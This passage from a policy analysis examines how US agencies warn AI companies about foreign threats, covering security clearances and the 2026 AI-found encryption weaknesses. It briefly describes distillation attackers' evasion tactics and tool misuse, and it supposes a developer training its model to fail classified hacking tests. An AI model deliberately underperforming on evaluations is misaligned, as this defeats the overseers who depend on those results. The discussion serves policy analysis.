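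The memorandum gives the NSA's part of the work to its AI Security Center. The agency set up the centre in 2023 to bring together its experts on AI, mathematics and cybersecurity, according to NSA (2025). The agency has since renamed it the Super Intelligence Security Center, after Trump's preferred term for AI. The NSA's web page *Super Intelligence Security Center* gives the centre's purpose as promoting secure AI in national security systems and the defence industry. Section 4(c) appears to widen that purpose, because an AI company that sells only to the public falls outside both areas.

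The centre sits inside the NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which has experience using secret knowledge to help companies. At a conference in 2024, Jami Wise, an NSA official who worked on China, described a case in which the agency knew that hackers were targeting a particular capability offered by a company that worked with the collaboration centre. The NSA bought one of the devices involved for its own experts to examine, while working with four industry partners to reduce the danger, The Washington Times (2024) reported. Something similar could work for a flaw in software that several AI companies use, but not for the engineer's case, because there is no product for the NSA to buy and examine.

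CISA's role is less certain. Two days after the deadline, Geller (2026) reported in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that the agency had no visible role in the government's latest AI security project. CISA runs the clearance programmes for infrastructure staff, so leaving it out could make it harder for AI company staff to get clearances.

### The September advisory on copied models

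In a memorandum of 23 April 2026, quoted in Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, promised to tell American AI companies which foreign actors were copying their models on an industrial scale and what tactics they used. About four and a half months later, the government published an advisory that identified such actors and described their tactics.

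NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies say these companies have used millions of requests to extract billions of tokens (the small units of text that models process) since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They also identify the American models each company copied, saying, for example, that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi-K3 model.

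According to the advisory, the copiers avoid getting caught by sending requests through resellers known as "transfer stations", which get around American companies' geographic restrictions and make the requests harder to trace. They also buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams of developers. If a company blocks one route, their software switches to another.

The agencies recommend that AI companies look for suspicious patterns, such as new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage. They also recommend that companies subtly change the answers they give to suspected copiers, to make those answers less useful for training, and compare findings with other AI companies, cloud providers and resellers.

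All of this comes with an explanation and no restrictions on sharing, so a head of security can forward it to her whole staff. It also reveals little about its sources. For example, the advisory says that MiniMax used Claude Code for its own software development and tried to trick the tool into operating as if it were a MiniMax product. An outsider can't tell whether the agencies learned this from Anthropic's account records or from a spy in MiniMax's office.

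The companies already knew some of this intelligence. In February, Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. Those three companies make up half the advisory's list, which was published more than six months later. China's commerce ministry rejected the advisory's accusations the day after publication, saying they had no factual or legal basis.

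Anthropic's figures also show why the agencies want companies to compare records. The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, which would not look strange for a busy programmer. The pattern appears only when someone connects the accounts, which is harder for each AI company when a copier spreads them across several.

Uncertainty about antitrust law discourages this. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have shared some information about copying through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Just Security cites a Bloomberg report from April that they shared little because they were unsure what competition law allowed. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission issued a statement to reassure companies that wanted to share cybersecurity information. The article's author, whose organisation has asked for similar guidance on AI, thinks narrow sharing about copying would probably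 be lawful even without it.

The advice to alter answers is difficult to follow because, the agencies warn, copiers check the quality of answers to detect such defences. Changes small enough to escape notice may leave the answers good enough to train on. A company that wrongly suspects an ordinary customer would also give that customer worse answers without telling them.

At least one detail in the advisory looks wrong. It lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic did not release that model until September 2025. The mistake may be only in the dates. A company can't check the rest of the advisory against the underlying intelligence, but it can check the claims about its own models against its own records.

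### The NSA's December statement

On 8 December 2026, the NSA said that foreign intelligence services "are actively targeting" AI companies' "models, research, and people", and that it was working with the companies to defend against the threat (Lotz, 2026, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*). The word "people" is the closest the agency came to mentioning the case of the recruited engineer.

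The statement doesn't name the companies or explain what the work involves, so the NSA could be briefing cleared executives every week or holding occasional meetings about basic security such as passwords. The agency also had a reason to emphasise cooperation. *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, suggests that the NSA was responding to reports that it had pressed AI companies to pause cryptography research. The statement is good evidence that the NSA believes foreign services are targeting these companies, but weak evidence that the companies are getting useful warnings.

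The FBI's public advice at the time was also general. *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months to boost cyber threat* (Stan, 2026) describes the FBI's 90-day Countershift campaign, which identifies six changes in how attackers work and recommends one defensive step for each. The advice may help a hospital or a small business more than an AI developer with a large security team.

The table compares what the government has ordered or promised on each kind of threat with what it has made public. Agencies may have shared more in private.

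| Threat | Ordered or promised | Made public |
|---|---|---|
| Copying through a model's outputs | Information on the actors and their tactics | Advisory naming six companies, their methods and the models they copied |
| Recruited employees | Partnerships that may include help with vetting | Statement that foreign services target the companies' people |
| Theft by hackers | Partnerships that may include threat intelligence | Statement that foreign services target models and research |
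| Misuse of a model for hacking | Classified tests of models' hacking ability | General FBI advice on attackers' methods |

Companies have received more public detail about copying than about any other threat, but they already held much of the evidence. They would find it much harder to discover a recruited employee, and the public record contains only a general statement about that threat. Agencies can't safely publish much more about it, so they may have told companies more in private.

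### What classified model tests tell a company

Three days before the memorandum, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which tells the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack. The agencies are to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". After consulting other officials, the NSA's director decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model".

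A developer that joins the voluntary part of the scheme can ask whether a model it is still building qualifies. It should be able to get a yes or no, but the order doesn't entitle it to see the test questions, the threshold or its model's score. Christopher Koopman, who runs the technology policy group the Abundance Institute, objected that companies can't see or contest the test. In a post quoted by Breaking Defense (2026), he wrote that they can't decline the label even if they refuse to hand over a model.

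The missing details could matter. Suppose the NSA sets 40 hacking tasks, and any model that completes at least 30 is covered. A company whose model completes 31 would get the same answer as one whose model completes all 40. If a company knew which tasks its model had completed, it could train the model to refuse similar requests and watch for customers who make them. But it could also train the model to fail those 40 tasks while leaving its other hacking skills intact. The tasks might also reveal techniques that the NSA uses itself. A reasonable compromise would be to tell the company which kinds of attack its model is good at, without showing it the tasks.

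The order is unclear about who would decide when to share assessments with developers. The Office of Senator Budd (2026) read it as leaving that to the NSA's director, but the director's power may extend only to deciding which models qualify. In that case, the three agencies would have to agree among themselves on sharing assessments with developers, and a developer that wanted its results would not know whom to persuade.

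Budd's letter also mentioned reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, had been told to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. If the reports are right, developers may have lost a public source of test results while the government was building a secret one.

The agencies had until 1 August to set up the tests and the voluntary scheme. Defense One noted that Kosiba's remarks later in August did not establish that the scheme was fully running or that any company had provided a model through it. The White House had told developers that the scheme would exclude open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify.

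Even a full test report would cover only what a model can do, so a company would not learn from it who wants to steal the model. But the report could help a head of security argue for a bigger budget, because a hostile intelligence service would probably want a model that the NSA considers dangerous.

### The proposed AI information-sharing centre

In July 2025, Trump's AI Action Plan called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, or AI-ISAC, like the centres banks and utilities use to exchange warnings. DHS was to set it up with the Commerce Department's AI testing body and the Office of the National Cyber Director, Cybersecurity Dive reported.

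The centre was still in development in February 2026. Nick Andersen, then head of CISA's cybersecurity division, called it the subject of an "ongoing policy dialogue" and did not know when it would be ready, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). He said the government wanted to take the time to get its relationship with the industry right.

The information technology industry already has a centre for sharing threat information, IT-ISAC. Its *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argued for using the existing centres instead of creating another, which would be quicker because they already have members and established ways of sharing. This makes most sense for threats that AI poses to everyone, such as better phishing emails. But a small group of AI developers might speak more freely about stolen weights or a suspected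 spy if banks and software firms were not included.

In January 2025, CISA released a guide to a voluntary process for sharing information about AI security among federal agencies, companies and foreign partners (CISA, 2025). The guide created no duty to warn anyone.

The government moved faster on software flaws. In July 2026 the White House announced a group that would bring AI developers together with operators of essential services, as Executive Order 14409 required. Its members are to share vulnerabilities that advanced AI systems find and to coordinate their responses, according to Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). An AI company might learn through the group about a flaw in its own software, but AI companies mainly give information to others, because their models find the flaws.

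### What the companies tell governments

In April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each gave a classified briefing to staff of the House Homeland Security Committee about their new models' hacking abilities. A committee aide said the briefings also touched on Chinese companies copying American models, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models*. OpenAI said it had also briefed other House and Senate committees and the White House that week.

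The briefings were classified, so at least some of the companies' representatives probably had clearances or special permission to attend. The aide did not say who the representatives were or whether they learned any secrets in return.

The same month, OpenAI showed its GPT-5.4-Cyber model to about 50 federal cyber defence staff in Washington. It also began briefing the other members of the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* reported that government applicants had to pass the same vetting as commercial customers before they could use the model. The briefings were partly sales meetings, but Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, told the Washington audience that the company also hoped to build channels for sharing threat intelligence.

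A White House memorandum of 7 December gives agencies 12 months to promote voluntary reports of cyber incidents, including those that companies have no legal duty to disclose. Stan reported that agencies are to propose ways to reduce the legal risk for companies that report incidents, although the companies would still have to fix the weaknesses they report.

A bill on model copying that the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced in April takes a similar approach. It would create a confidential channel for companies to report copying to the government. A Just Security article presumes that the government would share information in return, but the provision it describes covers only the information companies send.

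### Britain, the European Union and Asia

Other governments have also given technology companies general warnings about spying. In October 2023 the heads of the Five Eyes security services appeared together in California to warn about Chinese theft of technology, including AI. Their agencies later published Secure Innovation, joint security advice for start-ups. Secure Innovation explains how to protect valuable research and check investors, and is about as specific as the NSA's December statement.

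Britain could send AI companies more precise warnings through its Industry 100 scheme, and Japan and Canada could do so under their laws on sharing information with companies. It is unclear whether any of the three has warned an AI developer this way.

The European Union has stronger rules on what companies must report. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to regulators and to protect the models against cyberattack. Those reports could help officials notice that several developers face the same attack. Company staff would still need clearances from member states to receive a classified reply.

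Warnings are also harder to pass on within companies that work in several countries. If Britain learns that a foreign intelligence service has recruited an engineer at an American-owned laboratory in London, it may be able to brief the laboratory's security chief. But the administrators who can cut off the engineer's access may be in California, where Britain has no power to give them security clearances.

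## Which AI company staff can be cleared, and which companies are left out?

Only American citizens can hold a US security clearance, so some of the people who build and protect AI systems in the United States can't hear a classified warning about their own work. Other employees qualify but don't want the government to investigate their private lives. Some companies have difficulty taking part because of their size, owners or home country.

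### Citizenship

According to DCSA's *Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities*, non-citizens do not qualify for a clearance. That excludes permanent residents and people on work visas. Immigrants who have become citizens can apply, and the eCFR lists a naturalisation certificate among the documents that prove citizenship.

In rare cases, an employee who is not a US citizen can get a limited access authorisation, which lets them see particular classified information without a clearance. This is allowed only when a government contract urgently requires the person's unusual skills and no American who has or could get a clearance is readily available. A senior official at the contracting agency must approve it. DCSA caps the access at Secret and cancels it when the programme ends, but still requires the deeper investigation normally used for Top Secret. Before applying, the company needs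 an export licence or a written government decision allowing the disclosure.

This exception would rarely help with a threat warning, because it does not cover intelligence information. It also excludes Top Secret material and anything officials have not approved for release to the person's own country. The eCFR excludes classified information supplied by a third country's government too, although DCSA says it can be shared if that government consents in writing. Non-citizens can't get temporary eligibility either. The emergency clause in Executive Order 13526 is more useful, since it does not exclude foreigners.

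There are few good figures on how many AI staff the citizenship rule excludes. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) say that AI research relies heavily on foreign-born researchers, but they give no percentage. An older estimate comes from the think tank MacroPolo, which traced the careers of researchers with papers at the 2022 NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Of those working in the United States, 38% earned their first degree in China and 37% in the United States.

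That estimate is rough, because it includes universities and is based on where researchers earned their first degrees, not on their citizenship. If half of those with foreign first degrees are now US citizens, about three in ten of all the researchers would still be ineligible. At the invented company, that would be about 19 of the 60 people who can copy the model weights.

Citizenship matters less for a warning about theft, because the head of security can restrict access without briefing the researchers. A warning about sabotage is harder to handle this way. Suppose an agency learns that someone has tampered with a model's training data, and the only person who knows that data well is a Canadian. The agency could brief her American manager, who could ask her to recheck certain files but couldn't tell her why or describe the fault she should look for.

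### What vetting asks of staff

Employees who are citizens may still find the process unwelcome. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes investigations that cover a person's finances, foreign contacts and travel, drug use, mental health treatment, employment history and social media. The process may also include a polygraph test.

Investigators want to know whether a foreign intelligence service could bribe, blackmail or pressure the applicant. Large debts matter because they make a bribe more tempting. An AI researcher with parents in Shanghai and co-authors in five countries has far more to declare than a colleague with no foreign ties, even though she has done nothing wrong. Applicants may also have to explain cannabis use to a federal investigator, even if California law allowed it.

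If she applies through a government contract, her company's security officer also reads her questionnaire to check that it is complete. The eCFR forbids the officer from sharing her answers within the company or using them for anything else. She may still not want a colleague to know about her debts.

Mitch and colleagues warn that requiring clearances for sensitive research jobs could shrink the pool of recruits and slow the work. They also describe a lighter alternative, in which the government would check employees for ties to foreign intelligence services and tell the company about any risk, without granting clearances. The checks could include foreign staff, though DCSA would need new legal authority to do this.

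Chemical plants once had to check workers against a terrorism watchlist. The checks identified at least ten people with suspected terrorist links who had sought access to the plants. Such checks could help managers at an AI company decide whom to trust with the model weights, but passing would not entitle an employee to receive classified information.

### Foreign ownership

A company's owners can also keep it from getting a facility clearance. The rules treat an American company as under foreign control or influence if a foreign interest has power over its management that could expose secrets or disrupt classified work. eCFR's *Foreign ownership, control, or influence (FOCI)* counts this power even if it has not been used. Such a company is ineligible until it puts safeguards in place, and in the worst cases no safeguard is enough.

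| Foreign interest's position | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|
| Too few votes to put anyone on the board | Board resolution that keeps the investor away from secrets |
| Entitled to a board seat, but not in control | Agreement that puts at least one cleared American on the board as an outside director |
| In control, and wants a say in the business | Special agreement, plus a finding that access to the most sensitive information serves the national interest |
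| In control, but willing to give up its votes | Cleared Americans vote the foreign owner's shares |

An AI start-up would probably need only a resolution if a foreign state's investment fund owned 3% of it and had no board rights. The American branch of a foreign AI company would face a much longer process. If it operated under a special agreement and needed compartmented intelligence, ODNI would also have to agree, and the rules give it 30 days to respond or ask for more information.

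CCIPP, the DHS programme for infrastructure companies, has a narrow exception. DHS may sponsor a foreign-controlled company if the other agencies responsible for industrial security accept the safeguards. If they don't, DHS can ask the president's national security adviser to decide. But the information must be releasable to the owner's country. The exception might allow DHS to warn a British-owned company about Russian hackers, but not to warn it that the British government was behind a theft.

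DHS's separate programme for individuals may offer another way in, because it clears a person without approving the employer.

### Proposals for sponsorship, and the hiring of former spies

Gekker and colleagues want agencies to formally sponsor clearances for AI company staff and to help AI companies obtain and keep facility clearances. They also suggest that companies set up internal systems resembling clearances, with several levels of access to model weights and regular rechecks. Such a system could cover foreign employees but would not entitle them to government secrets.

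Their case rests partly on recent infiltration and theft. North Korean operatives have used stolen identities to get remote technology jobs at American companies, and a court convicted a former Google engineer of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets for China's benefit. Ordinary employment checks mainly cover criminal records and past jobs, so they could easily miss someone being pressured by a foreign intelligence service.

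The proposal has support, but the experts consulted ranked government background checks tenth for cost-effectiveness and left them out of the top ten for importance. They ranked sharing information about threats and incidents second for importance. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI labs. They disclose that some of the paper's recommendations could bring it business, though their examples are mostly about testing, auditing and standards rather than clearances.

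AI companies have been recruiting people with intelligence backgrounds. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly hires from the CIA as foreign spies target AI labs*, relayed a Financial Times report from November that OpenAI had recruited from the CIA and Anthropic from the US intelligence community. Anthropic's recruits work in "internal risk" roles, watching its own staff. OpenAI's head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, and Paul Nakasone, a former head of the NSA, sits on OpenAI's board. David Cohen, a former CIA deputy director, sits on an Anthropic advisory council.

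A former intelligence officer can make more sense of a vague warning than most executives can, and may know which official to call. If she left government recently, she may also be quicker to clear than someone who has never held a clearance. But she would still require a sponsor and a need to know.

The companies also have a more immediate reason to watch their staff. In October 2026, police arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. The engineer pleaded not guilty. Researchers said the case showed why AI companies need tighter control over employees' access to sensitive information (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026, *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem*).

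### Companies outside the circle

Mitch and colleagues report that Google and Microsoft already take part in classified intelligence sharing, while newer AI labs may lack the necessary infrastructure. A small lab would struggle to catch up, because the duties of holding a facility clearance could take up much of a ten-person company's time.

Developers of open-weight models need different warnings, because theft of the weights is a threat only before release. A spy could also tamper with a model so that every later user downloads a corrupted version. A programme that selected companies by the value of their secret weights would miss that danger.

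A foreign developer such as France's Mistral can't get an American facility clearance for its French offices. An American warning would normally have to reach the company through the French government.

A cloud provider with cleared staff may store the weights of a company that has none. An agency could tell a cleared engineer at the provider that hackers were after a customer's model, and the engineer could block a transfer of the weights without being allowed to tell the customer why. This might be the fastest way to protect a small lab. But some cloud providers develop their own models, so the lab could be relying on a competitor that knew more about the lab's security than the lab did.

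### The August 2026 dispute

Smaller companies had already complained about secrecy in another part of AI policy. In June 2026, Trump ordered a voluntary framework for reviewing new models, and on 4 August the White House met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other large companies to agree on it. The administration did not plan to publish the framework. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) cited a person familiar with the process who said that only a handful of companies were present when officials discussed it.

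The framework reportedly covers closed models that are "state-of-the-art" and pose national security risks, but the same person said officials had not clearly defined either condition. The list of "trusted partners" that would get early access to the most powerful models was secret. Companies that release open weights did not know whether they could submit a model, and some feared customers would prefer closed models that seemed to have government approval.

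Critics had different objections. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that wants stronger federal rules, said the public could not see how the government would protect them. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, saw the start of an arbitrary licensing system. Representative Lori Trahan wanted a civilian agency in charge. Other lawmakers also attacked the administration's "ad-hoc" strategy, according to *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026).

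The dispute was about testing models, but a classified programme to warn companies of threats could cause the same resentment. Although the government has good reason to keep an intelligence source secret, it has much less reason to hide the rules that decide which companies can join.

### Objections and replies

Secret briefings could give large companies a commercial advantage. Suppose 12 AI developers use the same tampered software library, but only five have cleared staff. If the agency briefs those five and then takes three weeks to prepare an unclassified version, the other seven stay exposed in the meantime and may lose data and customers.

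Executive Order 13526 forbids officials from classifying information to restrain competition, but it doesn't require them to brief every competitor. A better safeguard would be to send all 12 companies an action-only alert at the same time as the briefing. The cleared companies would still know more, but all 12 could replace the library that day.

Companies might also become dependent on the state. A chief executive who relies on an agency for warnings may hesitate to criticise it or refuse its requests. The company's head of security can appeal if the government denies her a clearance, but she has no similar way to challenge an agency that stops inviting her to briefings. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows that relations between an AI company and the government can break down.

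The usual reply is that AI companies already need the government, since no private security team can match a state's ability to detect foreign spies. Gekker and colleagues make this argument for the highest level of protection. It is persuasive about employees recruited by foreign spies, but the agency would still have leverage. Written criteria for choosing whom to brief would help, as would letting more than one agency sponsor a company's staff.

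The objection about silence is harder to answer, because a cleared employee can't warn the public if she learns in a briefing that a hostile state is using a stolen copy of her company's model.

AI companies already punish staff over confidential information. Abdullahi (2026) reported in October, in *OpenAI Fires Safety Researchers as Confidentiality and AI Oversight Collide*, that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling such information. Staff with clearances also risk prosecution if they mishandle classified information.

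Supporters of clearances can point out that a safety problem an employee found in the company's own records does not become classified because she later attended a briefing on foreign spies. The order also forbids classifying information to conceal lawbreaking or prevent embarrassment. But a cautious employee may still say nothing because she can no longer be sure which facts she learned in the briefing. A company could reduce this risk by briefing its security staff and including safety researchers only when a warning requires their expertise.

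### A staffing example

Suppose a large AI lab wants to be able to act on a classified warning at any hour. Nobody sits in an agency's offices overnight, but the lab always has people on call within an hour of a secure room. The example makes these assumptions:

- Security leads and infrastructure engineers are on call for no more than one week in four, and executives for no more than one week in three.
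- The lab needs a cleared lawyer only during office hours.
- A quarter of the cleared staff leave or change jobs each year, and it takes six months to clear a replacement. On average, one post in eight is therefore empty.

| Role | Task after a warning | People needed at any time | Cleared posts to allow for gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security lead | Hears the warning and agrees the response with the agency | 4 | 5 |
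| Infrastructure engineer | Restricts access to the weights | 4 | 5 |
| Executive | Approves costly steps, such as halting a training run | 3 | 4 |
| Lawyer | Advises on action against an employee | 1 | 2 |
| Total | | 12 | 16 |

The engineers may be the hardest to find. If three in ten are not citizens, and one in five of the rest refuses vetting or fails it, 56% can get a clearance. The lab would then need about nine engineers with the right skills to fill five posts, and a small developer might have only two.

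If six labs each wanted 16 people cleared through DHS, they would need 96 nominations, about 17% of the 550 that DHS expected to handle in a year across all infrastructure sectors. A lab on the contract route could shorten some of the gaps between one cleared employee and the next, because the eCFR lets it request an investigation once a recruit has accepted a job that requires immediate access to classified information.

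The lab could manage with fewer cleared staff if its board authorised some actions in advance. The board could let any security lead freeze copying of the weights for 48 hours or pause a training run for six hours. Engineers could then carry out these instructions without hearing the reason, so they would not need clearances. At the earlier illustrative figure of $2.4 million a day, a six-hour pause would cost $600,000.

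This version needs five security leads and perhaps two executives for decisions beyond those limits, which makes seven people instead of 16. The executives would not always be reachable, but the security leads could protect the weights until one of them was. Seven people would also be easier to justify to a sponsor.

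## What happens when the secret starts inside the company?

Sometimes an AI company makes a sensitive discovery itself. In 2026 researchers at AI companies found weaknesses in encryption, the mathematics that protects bank logins and private messages, and told the US government. Officials then considered restricting the research, and one proposal would require security clearances for the people doing it.

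### The encryption discoveries of 2026

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies and the Trump administration had been privately discussing mathematics that could help break encryption since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that they were making much faster progress on it than expected. They had not broken encryption, but they believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause this work. Some intelligence officials feared that China might steal it.

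The government first told the public on 2 December, when the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affected the security of some encryption in current use but did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The NSA did not name the affected systems. It also urged operators of classified and military networks to move faster to post-quantum encryption, which relies on mathematics that should resist future quantum computers. Eight technology companies supported the faster transition, according to Paoletto in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*.

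Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026) that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies said the weaknesses did not affect the federal post-quantum standards or pose an immediate threat to the public. They had reported the weaknesses promptly and consulted officials closely "on what to disclose and when". They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods. They were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks.

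On 6 December, Reuters reported that the NSA was considering rules for such research. The story, carried in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), relied on two unnamed sources, who described three proposals:

- People in the AI industry would need US security clearances for sensitive cryptography work.
- The NSA would get a first look at any significant findings from code-breaking with AI.
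- Companies would limit their customers' ability to find weaknesses in encryption.

The NSA had shared the proposals with the companies. Reuters could not establish whether the proposals would become formal requirements, how widely they would apply, or which agency would enforce them.

### Conflicting accounts of the pause

The two Reuters sources said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused at the NSA's request. One said Anthropic had paused in October, and both said Google's work had nearly stopped in November. But VandeHei wrote that it was unclear whether every company had complied. According to Constantin (2026) in *NSA AI cryptography curbs*, earlier reports had covered only OpenAI and Anthropic.

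Anthropic and OpenAI did not mention a pause in their statement. Anthropic had also published research on 30 November about lattices, the mathematics behind some of the new post-quantum standards. It may have finished that work before October, or the pause may have covered only attacks on older encryption.

On 8 December the NSA said it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports". It told Lotz that its collaboration with the companies meant they could develop their technology "at full speed with confidence". *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) presented this as a rebuttal of reports that the agency had asked for a pause. But the NSA did not specifically deny asking for a pause or proposing the rules. Its officials may believe that stopping one sensitive line of research does not slow technology as a whole.

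Several news organisations have reported the request, so it is fairly well supported, though some may have relied on the same sources. How much work each company stopped is less certain.

Officials also described the danger in different ways. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) noted that the NSA, in its own notice of 2 December, called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information, although it had joined the more reassuring statement that day. Both descriptions could be accurate if exploiting the weaknesses would take enormous computing power. A hostile state might pay for that computing power to read a few military secrets long before criminals could afford to use it against ordinary bank customers.

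### Can the government classify a company's mathematics?

Under Executive Order 13526, officials can classify information only if the government owns, controls or produces it, or if someone else produces it for the government. This limit protects a company's research from classification as well as its login records. A proof written by a company's mathematician as part of her job normally meets none of these conditions. The order defines control as the originating agency's authority to regulate access to the information, so an agency can't gain control of a private discovery just by declaring it dangerous.

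If the company reports a weakness to the NSA, the NSA can classify its own analysis of how to exploit it, but the company's original notes still belong to the company. That changes if the company did the work under a government contract or used classified information that the NSA had supplied.

The order also forbids officials from classifying basic scientific research that is "not clearly related to the national security". This rule probably wouldn't protect research on breaking widely used encryption, because foreign governments and armies depend on it too. The company has a better argument that the research doesn't belong to the government.

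A 1985 presidential directive, National Security Decision Directive 189, takes a similar approach to government-funded fundamental research at universities and laboratories. It keeps the results unrestricted as far as possible and makes classification the means of control when national security requires control. It doesn't give officials a separate power over research that a company funds on its own.

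### Invention secrecy orders

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the US government restrict some private discoveries. The patent office shows sensitive applications to defence agencies. If an agency concludes that disclosure would harm national security, the patent office must withhold the patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret. The order can apply even if the government has no ownership interest in the invention.

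An order normally lasts up to a year, but the office can renew it for as long as an agency says the danger continues. The inventor can appeal to the Secretary of Commerce and seek compensation. Deliberately disclosing the invention is punishable by up to two years in prison.

The government has used this power against cryptographers. In 1978 George Davida, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, received a secrecy order after applying for a patent on an encryption device. The government withdrew the order within months, after public protests.

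In 1987 the US patent office, at the Army's request, imposed a secrecy order on three researchers at Israel's Weizmann Institute. They had applied for a patent on a way to prove one's identity without revealing a secret. The order was hard to obey because they had already presented the work at conferences, and the government soon withdrew the order.

An AI company can usually avoid such an order by not applying for a patent. It may also have little to patent, because American law does not allow patents on abstract mathematics. A company that found a weakness in encryption would probably have more reason to keep its method private than to patent it, so the act would not support a general clearance rule for its researchers.

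### Nuclear restricted data

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 goes further. It treats information about designing, making or using nuclear weapons, or producing the material for them, as restricted data unless officials have declassified it. Restricted data is often called "born secret" because the definition doesn't depend on who discovered the information. A company's AI model could in principle generate restricted data without access to any government document.

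The Department of Energy has applied the law to privately developed technology. In 2001 it classified parts of a process that Silex Systems, an Australian company, had developed for enriching uranium with lasers.

The government's power to stop a private person from publishing restricted data is less certain. In 1979 the government persuaded a federal judge to block the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about hydrogen bombs. It dropped the case after another publication printed similar information, so no higher court decided whether the law was constitutional.

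This power wouldn't cover the encryption discoveries, even though nuclear forces use encryption, because Congress limited restricted data to specified nuclear subjects. No equivalent law covers mathematics.

### What could support a clearance rule?

If a company's research isn't classified, its mathematicians don't need clearances to read it, and the NSA would need another legal basis for keeping uncleared colleagues from seeing it. Reuters noted that the government had rarely used clearance requirements to restrict theoretical science.

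The simplest basis for government controls would be the company's consent. A company could sign a contract to study encryption for the NSA, and the results would then be information produced for the government. It could also agree to use government vetting for its own sensitive projects without making the research classified. Employees who refused vetting could work on other projects.

Voluntary review has a precedent in cryptography. In 1981 a study group of academics and officials recommended that cryptographers let the NSA see papers before publication and consider its objections. The group had formed after the NSA's director, Bobby Inman, warned that open research could harm national security. Authors could ignore the NSA's advice, whereas the clearance proposal could prevent some people from doing the research at all.

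Consent is less meaningful if officials can punish a company for refusing. An AI company may want military contracts, early threat warnings or a quick review of its next model. VandeHei reported that the administration had already rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, and he compared this to a secret regulatory regime. The First Amendment limits officials' power to pressure companies into suppressing speech, but a company may choose to accept an informal request rather than challenge it in court.

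Export controls offer another possible basis. The Commerce Department can require a licence before a company sends certain code-breaking technology abroad or shares it with some foreign employees in the United States. But these rules don't require a clearance, and they generally treat permanent residents like citizens, while a clearance rule would exclude permanent residents too.

Export rules also exempt fundamental research whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share. The exemption doesn't apply if the researchers have accepted restrictions for commercial or national security reasons. A company that agreed to keep its work secret could therefore lose the exemption and need a licence to discuss the work with a colleague in London. The need for a licence would depend on how closely the work matched the technology on the control list.

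Congress could write a new law, but a law that stopped mathematicians from publishing or discussing their own ideas would face a constitutional challenge. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student at Berkeley, challenged export rules that restricted his encryption software. A federal judge and then an appeals panel agreed that source code was protected speech. The appeals court withdrew the panel's opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rules before the court reached a final decision.

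Consent is therefore the most plausible basis for the proposed rule under existing law. It would also leave the largest gap, because a company that refused, or a university using a similar AI model, could continue the research.

### What a company may lose by reporting a danger

Suppose an AI company finds a weakness that affects a bank, a messaging service and a foreign government. It could warn all three directly, but it reports the weakness to the NSA first because the agency can judge how serious it is. The NSA then asks the company to wait while officials decide what to release.

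The table shows how the company's freedom could change. Existing contracts and export rules may impose other limits.

| Whom the company wants to tell | It has only reported the weakness | It has agreed to consult officials first | The information is classified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own uncleared mathematicians | Free to tell them | Depends on the agreement | Generally barred |
| Customers and partners | Free to warn them | Warning may have to wait | Only an approved, releasable version |
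| A foreign government | Free, if export rules allow | Warning may have to wait | Only with US government approval |

Anthropic and OpenAI chose to consult officials, but they did not say whether they had agreed to any binding limits or whether they could have warned a customer over the NSA's objection.

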